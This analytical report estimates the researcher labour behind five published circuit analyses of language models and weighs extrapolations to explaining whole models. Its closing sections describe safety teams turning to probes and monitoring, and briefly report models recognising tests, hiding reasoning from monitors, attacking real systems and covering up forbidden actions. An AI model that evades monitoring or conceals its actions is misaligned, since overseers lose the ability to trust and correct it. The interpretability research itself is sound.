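The five manual analyses differ in model, task and quality of evidence, so any comparison of their labour is rough. The person-month figures below are all bounds or estimates, and the only stated duration is the "many months" for Chinchilla. Nobody recorded how long each difficulty lasted, so the last column uses the researchers' accounts to identify the one that seems to have delayed them most.

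| Task and model | People | Effort | Components found | Share of behaviour recovered | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, two-layer attention-only models | 4 on the framework, 2 of them on the small models | At most 48 person-months for the whole framework (*bounded*), probably 12 to 24 (*estimated*); no figure for the circuit alone | A previous-token head and several induction heads | 35% for the simple explanation, 89% after five revisions (in Redwood's model) | Building the theory and software; bugs |
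| Names, GPT-2 small | 5, of whom 3 probably did most of the work | 6 to 14 person-months (*estimated*) | 26 heads | 87% of the logit difference; 22% to 50% with causal scrubbing | Faulty averages; backup heads |
| Docstrings, four-layer attention-only model | 2 and a mentor | 2 to 4 person-months (*estimated*), at most 7 (*bounded*) | 8 heads | 64% of the accuracy above chance | A head with two functions; an unexpected source of position information |
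| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 3 | 2.5 to 6 person-months (*estimated*), at most 15 (*bounded*) | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers | 89.5% of the probability difference | Explaining the MLP layers |
| Multiple choice, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 7, of whom 1 did most of the experiments | "Many months" (*stated*) | 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, at the end of the circuit only | "Most" of the loss and accuracy | Rebuilding the software; classifying heads |

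### Tasks, tools and standards of proof

Dividing the estimated hours by the number of components gives similar results for three of the cases: 38 to 87 hours per component for names, 40 to 80 for docstrings and 36 to 91 for greater-than. This similarity is weaker evidence of a standard rate than it seems, because the estimates rest on similar guesses about what share of their time researchers spent on the work, and because a whole MLP layer with 3,072 neurons counts as one component, just as a single head does. At the same rate, the 45 components in the Chinchilla circuit would have taken 10 to 26 person-months, which is compatible with "many months", as are many other totals.

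The shares of behaviour recovered can't be ranked because each group used its own measure. For example, the docstring circuit's eight heads account for 64% of the model's accuracy above chance, but when Conmy and colleagues later tested the same heads, the average logit difference was below zero.

Some of the differences in labour come from the tasks. Hanna and colleagues could alter a greater-than prompt by changing one token, whereas Wang and colleagues had to invent sentences with three unrelated names after their first choice of averages gave misleading results. Heimersheim and Janiak avoided MLP layers by picking a model without any. Lieberum and colleagues had no smaller model that could do their task, so they had to make their software work on a very large one.

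The two later studies probably took less labour than the name study partly because they could draw on existing tools and findings. Wang's group devised path patching during the name study, and Variengien, who worked on both projects, could reuse it in the greater-than study. Heimersheim and Janiak had TransformerLens and already knew what a name mover looks like.

The standard of proof may matter just as much. A circuit of 13 heads passed the name study's faithfulness test, but the researchers doubled it to 26 to meet their completeness criterion. At their average rate per head, 13 heads would have taken 3 to 7 person-months, about as long as the greater-than study, in which Hanna and colleagues skipped the completeness check. The stricter standard could therefore explain the whole difference in time between the two studies. This estimate is rough, though, because the backup heads needed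 a separate search and probably took longer than the others.

### Multiplying by the number of behaviours

The obvious way to extrapolate to a whole model is to multiply. If a model has N behaviours and each takes L person-months to explain, the total labour is

T = N × L

The numbers of behaviours in this table are invented. A person-year is 12 person-months, or 1,920 hours.

| Behaviours | Labour for each | Total labour | Time for 100 people |
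|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 person-months | 167 person-years | 1 year and 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 person-months | 8,300 person-years | 83 years |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 21 person-years | 2.5 months |

The low estimate for the docstring analysis is two person-months, and the range for the names analysis includes ten. An experienced reader would need four hours for two attribution graphs, which record what happened on two prompts but aren't a tested explanation of a behaviour. The last two rows use the same assumed number of behaviours, so their totals differ by a factor of 400 only because of the labour assumed per behaviour.

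With a range this wide, the formula can support almost any conclusion. It also assumes that someone can count the behaviours, that each has one circuit, that explaining one doesn't save time on the next, that the published tasks are typical, and that researchers can tell when an explanation is finished. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

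### Counting behaviours and circuits

Choosing the right name can count as one behaviour or several, depending partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and suspected that each might involve a slightly different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task, in GPT-2 small and two other models. The circuits fell into families that depended on the template. If each family counts as a behaviour, N goes up although the model does nothing new. For greater-than, counting by circuit could instead lower N, since the circuit for years also handles prices and lists of numbers.

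A list of behaviours can also include only those somebody has noticed. Redwood's researchers made this point about their own work in 2022, and added that almost no interesting behaviour of any machine-learning model had been explained, even in tiny models. So there is no empirical basis for choosing 1,000 over 10,000 or a million.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the assumption of one circuit per behaviour more directly. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on how common they are in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model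 and 75 in total.

The circuits looked different from band to band, and those for rare words were larger. Even repeated runs within one band selected different connections. But when the researchers tested each circuit on words from the other bands, the connections found in only one band helped with all of them. A core of connections shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers concluded that the algorithm picked one of many interchangeable sets of connections each time.

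To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six models that used separate components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both the connections and the computations.

An analyst who took the 15 circuits in one model for 15 mechanisms would therefore overestimate the labour fifteenfold. Differences between circuits are a poor reason to raise N. But the study covers little more than one copying task, with a smaller replication on matching verbs to subjects. It also didn't separate positions in the text. Heimersheim and Janiak did, and that is how they discovered that one of their heads did two jobs. Analysts could also underestimate the labour. Bayat Makou and colleagues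 report that Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found models producing similar-looking repetition by quite different computations, so that one apparent behaviour would need two explanations.

The size of these circuits also makes them hard to explain by hand. Based on the researchers' percentages, a typical circuit for copying one word has about 440 connections in the smallest model and about 3,500 in the 410-million-parameter model. Moving the threshold by one step changes the number of connections by a factor of two or three, but hardly changes how well the circuit works on words from other bands. If labour depends on the number of connections, it depends heavily on the threshold, which has no single right value.

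### Parts that several circuits share

Wang and colleagues already knew about induction heads when they found them in the name circuit, which saved some work. If most circuits consist largely of familiar parts, later analyses should take much less researcher time than early ones. Merullo and colleagues tested whether circuits reuse parts in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by comparing GPT-2 medium's circuit for choosing names with its circuit for naming an object's colour. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the two circuits share about 78% of their attention heads.

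A slightly better formula takes this into account. Let c be the labour of finding and interpreting a circuit's components, s the share of components that researchers already understand, and v the labour that every behaviour needs regardless, such as designing prompts and testing the explanation. Then, ignoring the extra cost of the very first analysis,

T = N × (v + (1 − s) × c)

Suppose again that there are 1,000 behaviours at two person-months each, split equally between v and c. With s = 0.78, the total falls from 167 person-years to 102. Even if researchers already understood every component, it would fall only to 83. The saving depends on how the labour divides between c and v, and no figures for that have been published.

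The 78% may also be too high for an average pair of tasks, because these two are similar: both require the model to copy one of a few words from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues compared whole heads and extracted only one circuit per task, so we can't tell how much the overlap would vary from run to run. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit can hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit, so some of the shared heads may be ones the model needs for every task.

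There is also evidence of reuse in larger models. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B. The heads they had identified for one kind of subtask, induction, retained more than 90% accuracy on all the others.

Researchers can also test a known circuit on new versions of its own task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did this with the name circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adding one or two short remarks about Mary to the usual sentences so that her name appears two or three times before the model has to predict it. If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, it should fail on these prompts. GPT-2 small does perform worse on them, but the circuit did better than the whole model. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is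 1.

| Times the right name appears in the prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The explanation lies in the test, which ablates every path outside the circuit:

1. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads that detect repetition work mainly at the second "John", because no other position mattered on the original sentences.
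2. The test therefore removes the paths by which these heads could also report that "Mary" is repeated.
3. The S-inhibition heads receive only the report about "John", and suppress that name.
4. The name movers copy "Mary", which is always the right answer.

The full model passes on both signals, and at least one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's shortcut "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second "John". The circuit's faithfulness scores are well above 1, which shows that the old explanation doesn't cover the new prompts. An analyst who looked only at the circuit's near-perfect accuracy would miss this.

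The researchers then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained every component of the original, and shared 92% of its connections when the name appears twice and 85% when it appears three times. They also had added inputs from other words in the sentence. Most of the work of finding and labelling heads therefore carried over. Someone still had to notice that the test was misleading, work out why and run the search again, even though the new task differs from the original by only a few words.

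According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that a name mover head keeps its general function on different templates but responds to entirely different internal signals. An analyst who recognizes the head therefore knows what it does, but still has to work out what determines where it attends for each template, which was one of the slower parts of analyzing the name circuit.

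### Selection of easy tasks

Wang and colleagues called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They picked the name task largely because it is crisp and follows a simple rule. They expected such tasks to be easier to analyze, since a model that has to work in discrete steps is more likely to have a discrete part for each step and to use one circuit throughout. They warned that the task was probably unrepresentative of what models do and of what people would want to understand.

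The other groups selected in similar ways. Heimersheim and Janiak took the clearest example they could find, and Hanna and colleagues recommended tasks with definite right answers. Even the multiple-choice study left out how Chinchilla knows the answer.

The best available example of a task that wasn't chosen for being easy to interpret is Redwood's abandoned attempt to explain how language models choose between "is" and "was". Redwood found a huge number of small effects and no short description of the behaviour. Shlegeris suspected in 2022 that models perform well mainly by accumulating correlations and rules of thumb like these, and he doubted that researchers could use existing methods even to specify what an explanation of such behaviour should look like.

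For a behaviour of this kind, L may have no sensible value. Suppose that 1,000 effects of equal size determine a choice, and that each takes 40 hours to find and test, which is near the low end of the rates per component given earlier. Explaining 90% of the choice would then take 36,000 hours, or nearly 19 person-years. These numbers are invented, and real effects would vary in size, so an analyst could start with the largest. But a complete list would be too long for anyone to hold in mind, and a shorter description may not exist.

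It is hard to say how common such behaviours are, because one abandoned project and Shlegeris's opinion are little evidence. Researchers are less likely to write up a task that defeats them, so the five published tasks are easier than average, and the labour they took is too low a figure for L.

Inexperience works in the opposite direction, because the same researchers were inventing their methods as they went and several were new to the field. They lost time to faulty averages and bad substitute words that a later group could avoid by reading their papers. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't say which is larger.

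### The cost of the last few percent

The formula treats each behaviour as one unit of work, but none of the five groups fully explained the behaviour it studied. The time needed for a more complete explanation depends on how quickly the work gets harder as more of the behaviour is explained.

Suppose explaining 90% of a behaviour takes two person-months. The table compares two invented rules for how much labour it takes to explain more. Under the first, each halving of the unexplained part takes the same amount of labour. Under the second, each halving takes twice as much labour as the one before.

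| Share explained | Same labour for each halving | Labour doubles with each halving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 person-months | 2 person-months |
| 99% | 4 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 222 |

Explaining 1,000 behaviours to 99.9% would take 500 person-years under one rule and 18,500 under the other. Reusing components could not make up a difference this large.

Only the induction results are detailed enough to compare with these rules, and they are inconclusive. Redwood's first two revisions reduced the unexplained part from 65% to 24%, and the next three reduced it only to 11%. The task seems to get harder as it progresses, but Redwood didn't report how long any revision took.

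Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on its purpose. The published circuit was enough to show that GPT-2 small chooses names by looking for repetition, and to find sentences that confuse it. An analyst trying to rule out an unwanted behaviour would need to know that nothing in the unexplained part of the model could produce it. Neel Nanda mentored the docstring study, advised on the Chinchilla study and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the hope of ruling out deception by understanding so much of a model that the unexplained part would be too small to conceal it. He no longer expects anyone to get that far.

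### Two readings of the figures

The figures can be read as showing that a full manual explanation of a large model is impractical. The strongest support for this reading is the quality of the explanations rather than the total time, since a company could supply 167 person-years by hiring 100 people for 20 months. At two person-months per behaviour, those people would produce explanations about as good as the docstring one, which accounts for 64% of the accuracy above chance on a task chosen for its clarity, in a four-layer model. Many behaviours of a large model will be harder to explain. At least some of the work would also have to be repeated for a new model, as the apparent difference between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on the name task suggests.

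On the other reading, the time taken by first attempts is a poor guide to how long later work will take. Four people found induction heads during a year's work, and a year later Redwood scheduled one day for newcomers to reproduce the main results. Software now finds candidate circuits in minutes, and people can read an attribution graph in an hour or two. Extrapolating from the labour of 2021 would have greatly overestimated the time these steps now take.

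A dispute about neurons partly supports this reading. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most of the field believes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about 5,200. Using current AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning.

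Better ideas account for some of the change. Researchers had long cited one neuron in an image model, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. More hours spent on the old assumption would not have helped. In a preliminary audit of a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found one main job for about 90% of what the essay calls neuron poles, two related jobs for another 7%, and no explanation for 2% to 4%, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

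Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the essay in *I Can See Everything*, considers it a solid contribution but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and even the 70% for GPT-2 XL may rest on a looser test than the 1.7% did, since a neuron can have one main meaning and still do other things. Nanda similarly thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

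Explaining behaviour also takes more than labelling neurons. Nanda's example, in the Hindustan Times article, is a neuron for pointed objects that takes on a sinister function in combination with a neuron for socks. In a real case from the greater-than study, each important neuron in MLP layer 10 favours a fixed set of years, and the comparison appears only when many of them are added together. Even with a perfect label for every one of those neurons, someone would still have to work out how the sum behaves.

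The second reading therefore seems right about the steps that software has taken over, mainly finding parts and proposing labels for them. It has much less support for the other steps. Researchers still have to decide what to explain, understand how the parts combine and test the result, and there is no record of the time needed for any of these falling as fast as it did for searching. The first reading assumes that this remaining work will stay time-consuming, which is plausible but unmeasured.

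### How Nanda and Lindsey changed direction

Two leading groups have given up the aim of explaining whole models, or at least made it a lower priority. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he entered the field hoping to understand everything important inside a neural network. Reverse engineering a small model trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as on a clock) had encouraged him, because he found an unexpectedly elegant algorithm in its weights. He now says that full understanding "hasn't really panned out", because models turned out to be too messy. He used to think the field had a low chance of enormous success, and now thinks it has a high chance of moderate success. He doesn't want people to conclude that they should invest much less in it.

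On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and that it is well placed to work on, and it measures its progress by experiment. The eight include Arthur Conmy, who worked on the name study and ACDC, and János Kramár, who redesigned the software for Chinchilla, so some of the people with the most experience of circuit analysis now work on other things. Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, which had influenced him.

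The methods Nanda now favours need far less explanation per question. A probe is a simple statistical classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's internal activity, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Researchers can use one without knowing how the model works that out, and it uses little enough computation to run on every request. Nanda also described to 80,000 Hours an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A member of the winning team who was in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast, three hours behind, had started their working day, so this probably took a few hours. The team had a ready-made tool for breaking the model's activity into features and had to answer one question about the model, whereas Wang and colleagues set out to trace a computation from start to finish.

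Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes the successors of the group that discovered induction heads, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail. The applied work now centres on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

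Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why.

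Neither announcement is a judgement on the labour figures. Nanda's main reason is that models are messy, and Lindsey's is that safety work needs help now. Neither researcher mentions the hours a circuit takes. A team could make the same choice even if each circuit took a day, provided probes or investigations of particular incidents were more useful.

The two groups' new plans change what has to be counted. An investigator who wants to know why a model covered up one action has only that case to explain, and can stop when the cause is clear enough to act on. N becomes the number of incidents someone decides to investigate, which can be known, but L is still unknown because neither group has said how many hours such an investigation takes.
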